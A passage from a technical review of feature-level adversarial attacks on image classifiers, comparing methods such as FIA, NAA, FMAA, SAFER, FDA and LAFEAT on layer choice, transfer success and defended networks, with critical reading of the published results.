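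Comparing different papers is a poor way to isolate the effect of ε. Tao and colleagues measured a 36.8 per cent success rate for MI-FGSM on Inception-v3 with ε = 8, and Wang and colleagues measured 37.4 per cent with ε = 16. Both used ten steps of ε/10, but one paper used ResNet-34 as the source and the other ResNet-50, and their test images also differed, so the 0.6-point difference doesn't measure the effect of doubling the budget.

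### Why the budget protects early layers

The budget restricts a feature attack most directly in the first layers. A filter in the first layer computes a weighted sum of nearby pixel values, so a perturbation can change its response by at most

ε · Σᵢ |wᵢ|

where the wᵢ are the filter's weights. Take a simple edge filter that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour. At an edge between values of 150 and 50 its response is 100. With ε = 16, the attack can darken the bright side to 134 and brighten the dark side to 66, which leaves a response of 68. With ε = 8 the response stays at 84 or above, and with ε = 4 at 92 or above. An attack with ε = 16 can erase an edge of up to 32 levels, but it can only weaken a stronger one.

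The limit on how much an activation can change is looser in later layers, because each layer can multiply the largest possible change by the sum of a filter's absolute weights. ReLU and max-pooling cannot increase that change. If the sum were 3 at every layer, the limit at conv3.3, the seventh layer of VGG-16, would be 3⁷ε, or 2,187 times the pixel budget. No real perturbation is likely to reach this limit at every activation, but an attack can choose a pattern that grows from layer to layer, whereas the clean photograph was not chosen to do so.

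This agrees with Lu and colleagues' results from running Dispersion Reduction on different layers of VGG-16, where the standard deviation fell most in the middle layers. They infer that the budget prevents a large fall in the early layers, and that the standard deviation near the output starts too small to fall much further. They used only one budget, so this remains an inference. Repeating the measurement with ε = 4, 8, 16 and 32 would test it. If the budget limits the fall in the early layers, their standard deviation should fall further as ε grows, while that of the layers near the output should change little.

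## Which layer and which features should the loss act on?

Dispersion Reduction lowers the standard deviation of activations most in the middle layers of VGG-16. Attacking those layers also does the most damage to other networks, and later attacks on classifiers have confirmed that a feature loss works best on middle layers. Within a layer, the most effective losses weight each activation by an estimate of how much it supports the correct class.

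### The middle layers transfer best

Lu and colleagues ran Dispersion Reduction on one layer of VGG-16 at a time, using photographs from VOC2012, a standard dataset for object detection and segmentation. They tested the resulting images on two object detectors and two segmentation networks, which label every pixel. Attacking the middle layers lowered these networks' scores more than attacking layers near either end. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend running the attack on several layers and choosing one where the standard deviation falls a long way, which requires only the source network.

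Wang and colleagues, who introduced the Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) in 2021, repeated the test with classifiers as targets. They attacked various layers of Inception-v3 and VGG-16, and again the middle layers gave the highest success rates. *Enhancing the Transferability via Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack* reports the same for its own attack, FMAA, on five layers of each network. It also reports that the best combinations of two or more layers include layers from the middle.

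*Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (Luo, Ge and Wang, 2025) reports that, on Inception-v3, success rises on all targets as the chosen layer gets deeper, up to Conv_4a. Beyond Conv_4a it declines slightly on adversarially trained targets, and beyond Mixed_6a it drops sharply on every kind of target. Several neighbouring layers therefore work almost equally well, and the best choice depends a little on the target.

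Researchers have settled on similar layers, though not always the same one:

| Source network | Dispersion Reduction | FIA | FMAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | conv3.3 | conv3.3 | conv3.3 |
| Inception-v3 | End of the first group of modules | Mixed_5b | Conv_4a |
| ResNet-152 | End of the second block | End of the second block | End of the second block |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Not attacked | Conv_4a | Conv_4a |

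"Middle" is a loose description of these layers. In VGG-16, conv3.3 is the seventh of 13 convolutional layers, but in Inception-v3, Mixed_5b is the first of eleven modules, and Conv_4a comes just before it.

Wang and colleagues shortlisted a few middle layers for each source network, then chose among them by measured success. If they measured success on the target networks, they used information that a transfer attacker would not have. An attacker could instead compare layers on a third network, or use the rule from Dispersion Reduction.

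### Why early and late layers do worse

Wang and colleagues explain the result by what the layers represent. Early layers compute basic features that do not yet identify a class, so disturbing them barely changes the predicted label. Late-layer features are specific to the network, so a perturbation that disrupts them has little effect on other networks. Middle layers already separate the classes but depend less on the architecture.

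Lu and colleagues explain the early layers differently. They expect many vision models to share similar simple features there, which alone would make early layers the best to attack. But they think the pixel budget makes those layers hard to disrupt, and that the small standard deviation near the output does the same for late layers.

The layer tests do not distinguish between these explanations, because all of them predict that success rises and then falls with depth. Varying the budget would test Lu and colleagues' account. If late features are specific to one network, an attack on a late layer should still fool the source network but fail on others. Measuring how similar two networks' features are at each depth would test Wang and colleagues' account more directly. The evidence is also limited to a few convolutional networks, mostly with ε = 16.

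### How FIA weights the features

FIA's weights come from the derivative of the true class's score with respect to each activation. The attack has four steps:

1. Make 30 copies of the clean image, and in each copy set a random 30 per cent of the pixels to zero.
2. Run each copy through the source network and compute the gradient of the true class's logit with respect to the feature map at layer k.
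3. Add up the 30 gradients and divide the sum by its length. The result, Δ, holds one weight for each activation.
4. Change the image by ten steps of MI-FGSM to minimise the weighted sum of its features.

In symbols,

Δ = (1/C) · Σₙ ∂l(x ⊙ Mₙ, y)/∂f_k

L = Σᵢ Δᵢ · aᵢ,  ∂L/∂aᵢ = Δᵢ

where l is the true class's logit, Mₙ is the nth random mask of zeros and ones, ⊙ multiplies two arrays entry by entry, and C is the length of the sum. The weights stay fixed during the fourth step.

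In the four-channel example with clean activations (0, 2, 4, 6), suppose the summed gradient is (−1, 0, 2, 2). Dividing by its length, 3, gives Δ = (−0.33, 0, 0.67, 0.67). A descent step then pushes the 4 and the 6 down equally, leaves the 2 alone and pushes the 0 up. If the activations come after a ReLU, however, FIA cannot raise the 0 directly. Minimising the plain norm would push hardest on the 6 because it is the largest, regardless of which class it supports.

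Dividing by C has no effect on the perturbation, since it only multiplies the whole loss by a positive number.

The two-pixel network shows the benefit of the weights. Class A's score is the first feature, so Δ = (1, 0), and FIA lowers the first feature while ignoring the second. With α = 1, it moves the input from (10, 6) to (9, 7) and then to (8, 8), where B leads by 5. I-FGSM ends at the same point. The attack on the norm ended with B leading by only 1 because it also suppressed the second feature, which supports B.

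Unlike Dispersion Reduction, FIA needs a label to choose which class score to use. Its weights depend only on the correct class, so a feature that supports two breeds of sled dog equally can receive a large positive weight, even though lowering it reduces both breeds' scores and leaves the gap between them unchanged.

### How close is FIA to an output-loss attack?

If FIA computes Δ from the clean image alone, without masks, its first step is an I-FGSM step on the true class's logit. By the chain rule, backpropagating Δ from layer k to the pixels at that step gives exactly the gradient of that logit.

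Without masking, the two attacks differ from the second step onwards. I-FGSM recomputes the whole gradient from the current image, while FIA recomputes only the part below layer k and keeps the same weights for the part above it. With masking, the first step differs too, because FIA's weights come from 30 altered copies of the image.

Using a middle layer puts FIA between a one-step attack and a fully iterative one. If layer k were the input, the loss would be a fixed weighted sum of the pixels, and each pixel would move in the same direction at every step. With α = ε/T, the result would be a single FGSM step along the averaged gradient. If layer k were the logits, the weights would be 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest, and FIA would become an iterative attack on the true class's logit.

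FGSM transfers better than I-FGSM in several tests but is weaker on the source network, so an attack between the two might have some of both advantages. This could partly explain why FIA works best at middle layers, but not why Dispersion Reduction does, since Dispersion Reduction uses no weights from the layers above the one it attacks.

### What the averaged weights contribute

Wang and colleagues argue that a network relies partly on features of the object and partly on "noisy" features specific to that network. Random masking removes fine detail but preserves the object's shape and general texture. Gradients for object features should therefore agree across the masked copies, while gradients for noisy features should fluctuate and largely cancel when summed. In their examples, the averaged gradient is visibly cleaner than the gradient from one image and follows the object more closely.

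Their ablation compares three losses, which the attack raises:

- L₁ = Σᵢ |cᵢ − aᵢ|, the unweighted distance from the clean features c
- L₂ = Σᵢ Δ_clean,ᵢ · (cᵢ − aᵢ), with weights from the clean image alone
- L₃ = Σᵢ Δᵢ · (cᵢ − aᵢ), with averaged weights

Since c does not change, raising L₃ is the same as lowering FIA's loss. L₃ beat both alternatives by a large margin on every target. L₂ and L₃ differ only in the averaging, so the gap between them shows that weighting by the gradient is not enough and that the quality of the weights matters.

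The averaging may work for a different reason than the one Wang and colleagues give. All 30 copies pass through the same source network, so any feature specific to that network that remains after masking also remains in the average. Masking removes the dependence on particular pixels, which may be only part of what makes a feature specific to one model.

L₃ also uses information from 30 more images than L₁. A stricter control would also average the gradient of an output loss over masked copies. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a different group from FIA's, includes a close equivalent, MaskBlock, which averages the gradients of an output loss over images with different blocks masked. MaskBlock reached 41.9 per cent on Inception-v3, against 40.2 for FIA, but FIA led by 71.2 to 64.3 on VGG-16. Averaging over masked images may therefore account for much of FIA's transfer, whichever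 loss the attacker uses.

The FIA paper varied the masking rate from 10 to 50 per cent and the number of masked copies from 5 to 40, with Inception-v3 as the source. Masking half the pixels reduced success considerably, presumably because too little of the object remained. The best rate was 20 to 30 per cent against ordinary networks but about 10 per cent against adversarially trained ones, so an attacker who does not know how the target was trained cannot choose the best rate in advance. More copies helped, with diminishing returns, and the paper settled on 30.

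### Neuron attribution

A gradient measures the effect of a small change, so it can understate the importance of a feature that has already had its full effect. Suppose a class's score equals a feature's activation up to 3 and stays at 3 after that. The gradient is zero at an activation of 4, even though the feature supplies the whole score.

*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem, known as saturation, with the Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA). NAA averages the gradient along a straight path from a black image to the original image. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first three quarters of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.75. Multiplying this average by the activation of 4 gives 3, the feature's true contribution.

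In a real network, the exact contribution of one activation also depends on how quickly that activation changes along the path. Computing this for every activation in a layer would take nearly a million gradient operations at each point. Zhang and colleagues avoid this cost by assuming that two quantities are uncorrelated along the path: the effect of the activation on the output, and the effect of the pixels on the activation. The contribution of activation i then simplifies to

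Aᵢ ≈ (aᵢ − bᵢ) · Gᵢ

where bᵢ is the activation for a black image and Gᵢ is the average gradient of the output with respect to the activation. Each point on the path now takes one backward pass. Zhang and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that the two quantities come from different parts of the network. But both depend on the same image, so they may well be correlated. Exact contributions add up to the network's output, if a black image scores about zero, but the approximate ones need not.

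In its simplest form, NAA minimises the sum of these contributions. The black image's activations are constants, so the gradient of the loss with respect to activation i is Gᵢ. NAA is therefore very similar to FIA, but uses darkened copies instead of masked ones. The full version can also treat positive and negative contributions differently, using a parameter γ to set their relative weight and functions to emphasise large or small values.

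The saturation argument applies more clearly to a gradient from the clean image than to FIA, which already averages over altered images. Still, NAA outperformed FIA in all 32 transfer tests that Zhang and colleagues ran with four source networks, on average by 2.9 percentage points on ordinary targets and 10.6 on adversarially trained ones.

The larger figure is somewhat uncertain because FIA's scores differ between papers. On the adversarially trained targets, Zhang and colleagues' runs of FIA scored about four points lower than those in the original FIA paper when the source was Inception-v3, and almost four points higher when it was Inception-ResNet-v2.

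### Updating the weights during the attack

FIA's weights describe the clean image, but the image changes at every step. FMAA therefore recomputes the gradient from the current image and adds it to a running sum:

βₜ₊₁ = λ · βₜ + Gₜ / ‖Gₜ‖₁

Here Gₜ is the gradient with respect to the feature map at step t, averaged over 30 masked copies, and β replaces Δ. The attack masks 40 per cent of the pixels at the first step and 10 per cent at later steps. Over ten steps it uses 300 masked copies, ten times as many as FIA.

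FMAA sets the weight λ to 1.1, so older gradients count more at each step. By the tenth step, the gradient from the clean image counts 2.4 times as much as the newest one. FMAA therefore updates the weights but still relies most on the original image. In tests with λ between 0 and 4, values from 1 to 1.5 worked best. Success was lower at λ = 0, where the attack uses only the latest gradient. With λ = 0 and a single unmasked copy of the image, the attack would be MI-FGSM on the true class's logit.

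The gains over FIA depend strongly on the source network. The figures are in percentage points, and the averages for ordinary networks include the source itself:

| Source network | Gain on ordinary networks | Gain on adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 9.1 | 6.7 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 10.0 | 18.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| VGG-16 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

With VGG-16 as the source, FIA already succeeds on more than 90 per cent of images, which leaves little room for improvement. On Inception-v3, the published versions of the two attacks use different layers, so the layer may contribute to the gain. On Inception-ResNet-v2, both use Conv_4a, and the gain is at least as large. The extra gradients could explain the gain in every case, because FIA's success rate keeps rising, though more slowly, as the number of copies grows.

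### Changing the copies

Other attacks keep FIA's loss and still hold the weights fixed, but compute them from differently altered copies of the image. The Random Patch Attack (RPA) masks patches of several sizes instead of single pixels. Luo and colleagues argue that masking mainly disturbs the content of the image, while convolutional networks also rely heavily on textures and edges, so their attack, SAFER, changes both the content and the fine texture.

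SAFER makes each copy in two stages. BlockMix divides the image into 25 blocks and gives each one a 10 per cent chance of being replaced by a block from a photograph of another class. Self-Mix then converts the image into a spectrum of coarse and fine wave patterns. It rotates a copy of that spectrum by up to 45 degrees, adds it to the original spectrum at 40 per cent strength and converts the result back into an image.

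Luo and colleagues tested the two stages, BlockMix and Self-Mix, separately and together, with Inception-v3 as the source. Averaged over seven targets, the success rate was 27.0 per cent for their baseline, 48.6 with BlockMix, 60.8 with Self-Mix and 66.1 with both. FIA, which uses random pixel masks, averaged 59.7 on the same targets. Compared with FIA, BlockMix alone does considerably worse, Self-Mix alone is barely better, and the combination gains more than six points.

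The next table gives the change in average success relative to FIA in their tests, in percentage points. Each average covers four ordinary and three adversarially trained targets.

| Source network | RPA | NAA | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | +2.5 | +3.1 | +6.5 |
| Inception-v4 | +4.1 | +6.4 | +10.8 |
| ResNet-152 | +2.1 | +5.2 | +8.2 |
| VGG-16 | +0.3 | −2.3 | +1.5 |

SAFER performs best throughout, but its designers tuned its mixing strength and replacement rate on this kind of test. NAA does worse than FIA when VGG-16 is the source model.

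The printed algorithms for FMAA and SAFER probably contain a sign error. Both define the weights as gradients of the training loss, usually cross-entropy, and then minimise the weighted sum. As written, this would lower the cross-entropy and strengthen the prediction of the correct label. Both attacks have high success rates, so their implementations probably use the true class's logit, as FIA does, or reverse the sign.

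Yang, Liu and Ming (2025), in *SMP-Attack*, mask copies of the image with irregular patches of several sizes that follow its content. Their attack works through the layers in stages, from shallow to intermediate, instead of minimising one combined loss over several layers. They report better transfer than earlier attacks to both convolutional networks and vision transformers. They also found that the staged schedule considerably improves existing feature attacks, which suggests that the gain does not come from the new masks alone.

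### How large are the gains under common settings?

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues runs many of these attacks with a ResNet-50 as the source model, along with three variants. DANAA replaces NAA's straight path with a curved one. BFA takes its weights from images produced during an I-FGSM run, and is meant to suppress the features that matter only to the source model. P2FA changes the features directly several times and then searches for pixels that produce the changed features.

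| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIA | 71.2% | 40.2% | 12.6% | 33.1% |
| NAA | 61.6% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 39.0% |
| FMAA | 80.1% | 55.8% | 18.0% | 52.7% |
| DANAA | 86.3% | 69.9% | 23.4% | 51.6% |
| RPA | 85.8% | 76.3% | 35.9% | 62.1% |
| BFA | 94.1% | 84.8% | 52.7% | 82.3% |
| P2FA | 97.9% | 84.0% | 43.7% | 83.2% |

These gains are much larger than those in the earlier papers. RPA beats FIA by 36 points on Inception-v3 in the benchmark, but by less than one point in Luo and colleagues' test with ResNet-152 as the source. FIA scored 80.6 per cent on Inception-v3 in that test, twice its score in the benchmark. The benchmark's weaker source explains only part of the drop, since MI-FGSM fell by 15 points between the two tests and FIA by 40.

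The benchmark's settings for FIA, such as the layer, may therefore be a poor fit for ResNet-50. NAA shows signs of a similar problem, fooling its source model on only 84.7 per cent of images, compared with 97.5 per cent for ResNet-152 in the other test. Luo, Ge and Wang also co-wrote the benchmark paper, so the disagreement is not between rival groups. The newest attacks probably improve on FIA, but the benchmark is likely to overstate the improvement.

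### Attacking a few channels

A loss over a whole layer may disturb only a few of its features. Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, examined the LTP attack, which trains a second network to generate perturbations that maximise feature distance. In the VGG-16 layer they studied, LTP left 424 of the 512 channels largely unaffected. The most disturbed channels all responded to similar circular textures, and the same circular pattern appeared in nearly every attacked image.

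Their alternative trains a separate generator for each channel. They first trained all 512 generators for about 15 minutes each, then fully trained the 40 that transferred best to a DenseNet-121. With ε = 10, the best single generator had an average fooling rate of 84.0 per cent on 16 convolutional networks, against 71.5 for LTP. On seven transformers it reached 25.0 per cent, against 18.9 for the best earlier generator.

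This supports the idea that the choice of features matters and suggests a different way to choose them. FIA and its successors estimate which features are important to the source network, whereas Nakka and Alahi measure which ones transfer to another network. However, a generator learns a single way of perturbing images from a whole training set, while FIA optimises a new perturbation for each image. The concentration on a few channels may be weaker in attacks that optimise each image's perturbation separately.

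### Vision transformers

Better weights also improve the transfer of attacks from convolutional sources to transformers. With Inception-v3 as the source, Luo and colleagues found that RPA outperformed FIA by an average of 2.4 points across five transformers, NAA by 4.5 and SAFER by 8.8. SAFER's success rates ranged from 43.8 to 59.5 per cent.

A transformer source is a different problem, and the main experiments on FIA, NAA, FMAA and SAFER all use convolutional sources. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes two methods for transferring attacks between transformers. Pay No Attention ignores the attention layers' gradients during backpropagation, and PatchOut perturbs a random selection of image patches at each step. Neither uses a feature loss. The benchmark includes an attack on transformer features, DSVA, but it trains a generator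 instead of optimising each image.

The results on layers and weights may not carry over to vision transformers. A standard vision transformer keeps its feature map the same size in every block, so there is no shift from fine to coarse maps by which to locate the middle. The features passed between blocks can also be negative, because no ReLU stops them at zero. FIA's loss could therefore keep falling as the attack pushes a positively weighted feature further below zero, even after that feature has stopped supporting the correct class.

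## How does it compare with iterative FGSM on the attacked model itself?

On the network that supplies the gradients, output-loss attacks already change the predicted label of nearly every image, so a feature loss can raise the fooling rate only a little. FDA does raise it on some networks when the perturbation budget is small, while other feature attacks do worse than I-FGSM with momentum. FDA has a clearer advantage in pushing the original class further down the network's ranking.

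### Equal budgets on ordinary networks

Ganeshan and colleagues compared FDA with three versions of PGD, which is I-FGSM with a random start. Every attack used ε = 4 and took five steps of size 1. The table gives fooling rates.

| Network | PGD against the predicted class | PGD against the lead over the runner-up | PGD towards the least likely class | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 93.8% | 97.8% |
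| ResNet-152 | 99.5% | 99.6% | 88.2% | 97.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 99.2% | 99.1% | 89.1% | 99.8% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 94.2% | 94.6% | 74.3% | 99.6% |
| PNASNet | 92.6% | 92.4% | 81.4% | 99.0% |

FDA trails the best version of PGD by about two percentage points on VGG-16 and ResNet-152, and leads it by five or six on Inception-ResNet-v2 and PNASNet. The paper reports a test set of 5,000 images, but every rate for VGG-16 and PNASNet is a multiple of 0.1 per cent, which fits a sample of 1,000 better. Even with 1,000 images, the sampling error on rates this high is under one point, so these gaps are probably real.

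Ganeshan and colleagues attribute PGD's weaker results on the last two networks to vanishing gradients, but this explanation is incomplete at best. A signed step ignores the gradient's size, so a tiny gradient does no harm unless rounding errors turn it into zero or flip its sign. Rounding can be a problem when a very confident network makes the cross-entropy almost flat. But the version of PGD that attacks the lead avoids this flatness by using the raw class scores, and it did no better. PGD also had no trouble with ResNet-152, which is very deep too.

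A larger budget and more steps nearly remove the difference. At ε = 8 and ten steps, Ganeshan and colleagues changed every label on all five networks with FDA, and at least 99.3 per cent with the best version of PGD. They doubled the budget and the number of steps together, so it is unclear which increase helped PGD.

FDA's success depends heavily on the threshold between strong and weak activations. At ε = 4, using the mean across channels gave fooling rates of 100 per cent on Inception-v3 and 99 per cent on PNASNet, and a single mean for the whole layer did equally well. A single median for the whole layer gave only 85 and 73 per cent. This may be because more than half of a layer's activations are often zero after a ReLU. The median is then also zero, so no activation lies below it and the attack can only push the active units down. If so, the lower rates roughly measure how well suppression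 works without raising the weak activations.

Raising activations alone can also be a poor white-box attack. Ganeshan and colleagues adapted a data-free universal method to single images. At ε = 8, it changed 99.9 per cent of labels on VGG-16 but only 46.3 per cent on Inception-ResNet-v2.

### What a changed label hides

The fooling rate counts a husky relabelled as a malamute the same as a husky relabelled as an aeroplane. It also ignores what happens to "husky", which may still have the second-highest score. Ganeshan and colleagues therefore introduced two measures based on the ranking of all 1,000 classes:

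- New Label's Old Rank (NLOR) is the rank that the new label had before the attack.
- Old Label's New Rank (OLNR) is the rank that the original label has after the attack.

Suppose a classifier ranks husky first, malamute second and aeroplane 900th for the clean image. An attack that only swaps husky and malamute has an NLOR of 2 and an OLNR of 2. An attack that moves aeroplane to first place and husky to second has an NLOR of 900, but its OLNR is still 2. In both cases, an application that shows the top five labels would still include husky, the correct one.

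Ganeshan and colleagues average both measures over the images whose label changed. If the new label were a random choice among the other 999 classes, the average NLOR would be 501. These are the averages at ε = 4:

| Attack | ResNet-152: NLOR | ResNet-152: OLNR | Inception-ResNet-v2: NLOR | Inception-ResNet-v2: OLNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD against the predicted class | 21 | 247 | 75 | 314 |
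| PGD against the lead | 5 | 22 | 45 | 44 |
| PGD towards the least likely class | 594 | 90 | 314 | 67 |
| FDA | 413 | 380 | 493 | 488 |

These results follow from the loss each attack uses. PGD against the lead usually promotes a class that was already near the top, and the original class stays fairly close behind. PGD towards the least likely class promotes an unrelated class but has less effect on the original one. FDA promotes an unrelated class and also pushes the original one far down. On Inception-ResNet-v2, the new label's rank before the attack was almost what a random choice would give, and the original label falls to about the middle of the ranking. FDA had the highest OLNR on all five networks.

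A better output loss can narrow this gap. In their supplement, Ganeshan and colleagues combined the last two versions of PGD into one that uses a loss on the raw scores to raise the least likely class. At ε = 8, its OLNR was 688 on Inception-ResNet-v2, against 709 for FDA, and 663 on PNASNet, against 720. The gap remained wide on VGG-16, at 455 against 879. The NLOR values in the same comparison are unreliable, because four of the five printed for FDA are identical to those another table gives for PGD towards the least likely class.

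A higher rank doesn't help an attacker who only needs a wrong label, but it matters more when another system uses the features. Ganeshan and colleagues attacked Show-and-Tell, an image-captioning program, with full access to it and ε = 8. They scored its captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people. PGD lowered the score from 94.9 to 31.7, and FDA lowered it to 4.1, close to the 2.8 that the program scores when its input is white noise. An attack designed for captioning lowered it to 10.8.

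### What attacking one layer costs

The FIA paper gives a much less favourable picture of feature losses. Wang and colleagues, who introduced FIA, tested every attack with ε = 16 and ten steps. When source and target were the same network, they measured these success rates:

| Attacked network | MI-FGSM | NRDM | FDA | FIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 98.7% | 98.3% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 99.3% | 75.3% | 76.0% | 89.2% |
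| ResNet-152 | 99.8% | 95.4% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| VGG-16 | 100.0% | 93.2% | 95.7% | 99.8% |

MI-FGSM beats all three feature attacks on every network. Wang and colleagues write that FIA is the best feature attack in all cases, including white-box ones, but FDA does slightly better on Inception-v3.

FDA's 76.0 per cent success rate on Inception-ResNet-v2 is surprising, because in its own paper FDA changed 99.6 per cent of labels on that network with a quarter of the budget and half as many steps. The drop therefore can't be due to a small budget or a short run. The two papers also count success differently, but the FIA paper's success rate should normally be higher than the FDA paper's fooling rate, so this probably doesn't explain the drop either.

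The most likely cause is the choice of layer. The original FDA sums its loss over every non-linearity, including those close to the class scores. Wang and colleagues apply each feature attack to one layer per network, and on Inception-ResNet-v2 they use Conv_4a, which comes before all of the network's main modules, so the loss doesn't measure whether the disturbance persists through the many later layers. NRDM and FIA use the same layer and also have their lowest rates on this network, which suggests that the problem is not specific to FDA's loss.

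Attacking a single layer does not always reduce white-box success this much, since the same three attacks all exceed 93 per cent on the other networks. The layer's position and the length of the path from it to the output probably matter. Running FDA on Conv_4a alone, then adding later layers one at a time with the other settings fixed, would test this explanation. Wang and colleagues chose their layers for transfer, so they may have accepted lower white-box success.

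### Defended networks

Adversarial training leaves more room for attacks to differ, because it makes the network harder to fool. The defence that *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) introduced goes a step further. It trains the network to give similar logits to a clean image and an attacked copy of it, by adding a penalty to the usual loss:

J(x, y) + λ · D(z(x), z(x + δ))

Here z denotes the logits, δ the perturbation, D the distance between the two sets of logits, and λ the penalty strength.

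Ganeshan and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 trained this way. They also attacked Inception networks with simpler adversarial training, whose designers claimed robustness only to attacks of one or two steps. The table compares FDA's fooling rate with the best rate among the three versions of PGD.

| Defended network | ε | Steps × size | Best PGD | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, logit pairing | 8 | 2 × 4 | 79.7% | 80.3% |
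| ResNet-50, logit pairing | 8 | 5 × 2 | 87.2% | 80.0% |
| ResNet-50, logit pairing | 16 | 10 × 2 | 98.3% | 94.3% |
| ResNet-50, logit pairing | 16 | 20 × 2 | 98.4% | 94.8% |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 8 | 1 × 8 | 11.8% | 9.1% |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 8 | 5 × 2 | 97.9% | 99.7% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 8 | 1 × 8 | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 8 | 5 × 2 | 91.3% | 99.7% |

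With logit pairing, FDA matches PGD after two steps but gains nothing from five smaller steps, while PGD gains over seven points. FDA may have reached a point where lowering the feature loss no longer helps to change the label, as happens in the two-pixel example. On the two Inception networks, FDA gains more than PGD from extra steps.

FDA's main results table also has rows for an Inception-v3 and an Inception-ResNet-v2 that were trained on attacks made with several other networks. We can't draw conclusions from these rows because both contain the same twelve numbers. At least one row is probably a copying error, which also appears in the supplement.

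Longer runs of ordinary PGD defeat logit pairing. The defence's designers had claimed 27.9 per cent accuracy under targeted attacks with ε = 16. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, found that raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 in the designers' own code lowered accuracy considerably. With a standard PGD attack of up to 1,000 steps, they reduced accuracy to 0.6 per cent under targeted attacks and 0.1 per cent under untargeted ones. The designers replied that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released.

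Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual test images. Logit pairing sometimes made the loss surface bumpier and lowered the loss close to the image, which slowed gradient attacks without making the network more robust. If a feature-loss attack beats a short PGD run on such a network, it may therefore be faster but no stronger. A fair comparison has to run both attacks until they stop improving.

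FDA does worst against a network trained on strong multi-step attacks. On a CIFAR-10 model trained with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial method, it changed only 7 per cent of labels at ε = 8, while PGD against the lead changed 29 per cent. At ε = 16 the rates were 32 and 70 per cent. When few wrong labels are within reach, aiming at the nearest one probably works better, and FDA's loss does not do this. The result may not carry over to ImageNet, but today's robust models build on this type of training.

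The supplement also tests eight defences that alter the image before classification, such as blurring, JPEG compression and random resizing, on three ImageNet networks. At ε = 8 with five steps, FDA had a higher fooling rate than the best PGD version in 13 of 24 comparisons, barely more than half. At ε = 16 with ten steps, its rate was higher in 23 of 24. On Inception-ResNet-v2 with JPEG compression, for example, FDA changed 96.2 per cent of labels and PGD 79.8 per cent. Ganeshan and colleagues probably computed the perturbations without passing gradients through these defences. If so, the test measures how well a perturbation survives filtering, not what an attacker with full access could achieve.

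### Attacking hidden layers with trained classifiers

Adversarial training usually protects the final output, and hidden layers may remain easy to disturb. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) reported this weakness and used it in an attack that performed about as well as PGD. Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *LAFEAT*, developed the idea into a stronger attack, which works as follows:

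1. Freeze the network and attach a small classifier to each block of layers. The classifier averages each channel over all positions and computes class scores from the averages.
2. Train these classifiers to predict the correct label from the hidden features.
3. Find the block whose classifier helps the attack most. This is usually the block before the last.
4. Take signed steps that raise a loss on a mixture of the hidden classifier's scores and the network's own scores.

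The mixture is

z = β · h/σ_h + (1 − β) · s/σ_s

where h holds the hidden classifier's scores and s the network's own. Each σ is the correct class's lead over its nearest rival in that set of scores, and β sets the weight of the hidden layer. The attack raises the cross-entropy of z. Once the hidden classifier gives a wrong label, β drops to zero and the attack works only on the output.

Dividing the scores by the lead keeps the gradient usable. With scores of 20, 5 and 0, the softmax gives the correct class a probability of about 0.9999997, so the cross-entropy is almost flat. Dividing by the lead of 20 − 5 = 15 gives 1.33, 0.33 and 0, which lowers the probability to 0.61, where the loss has a clear slope. The correct class still ranks first.

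LAFEAT needs labels and a training set, unlike FDA or NRDM. Its loss also pushes the image towards a wrong class, because the hidden classifier turns features into class scores. It is therefore closer to an output-loss attack than to an attack that only shrinks or scrambles activations.

Yu and colleagues tested it on published defences for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but not for ImageNet. The table shows the remaining accuracy of five of the CIFAR-10 defences, with ε at or just under 8. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks, none of which uses hidden features in its loss.

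| Defence | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.50% | 53.08% | 52.98% |
| Feature scattering | 69.01% | 36.64% | 36.02% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.13% | 36.45% | 35.24% |
| Stylized adversarial defence | 78.68% | 13.42% | 11.16% |
| Manifold regularization | 77.68% | 1.35% | 0.22% |

Some defences look strong under PGD and collapse under LAFEAT, but AutoAttack exposes nearly all of the same weakness from the output alone. Across the 20 CIFAR-10 defences, LAFEAT with comparable computation always reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack, but on 12 of them the difference was at most 0.16 points, or 16 images in 10,000. These results support a weaker claim than Yu and colleagues' conclusion that researchers should stop testing a network only as a whole, from pixels to output.

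LAFEAT also improves on plain PGD in other ways, including a rescaled loss, a shrinking step size and runs aimed at each wrong class in turn. With these three alone, it beat AutoAttack on 9 of 14 defences, and adding the hidden layer raised that to all 14. In a separate test on a network with ordinary adversarial training, accuracy was 47.06 per cent under PGD, 41.21 per cent under LAFEAT without hidden features and 41.05 per cent under LAFEAT with them. Most of the gain over PGD there came from the other improvements rather than the hidden layer.

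Feature losses can also help build a defence. In *Removing Adversarial Noise in Class Activation Feature Space*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2021) made attacked images by maximising the distance between class-weighted features, then trained a second network to clean them. On SVHN, a set of small photographs of house numbers, this defence cut a classifier's error rate under PGD to 14.6 per cent, compared with 57.4 per cent for an earlier denoiser. The attack as printed starts from the clean image, where a distance loss has no gradient, so a working version must perturb the image first.

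### How researchers test robust ImageNet models now

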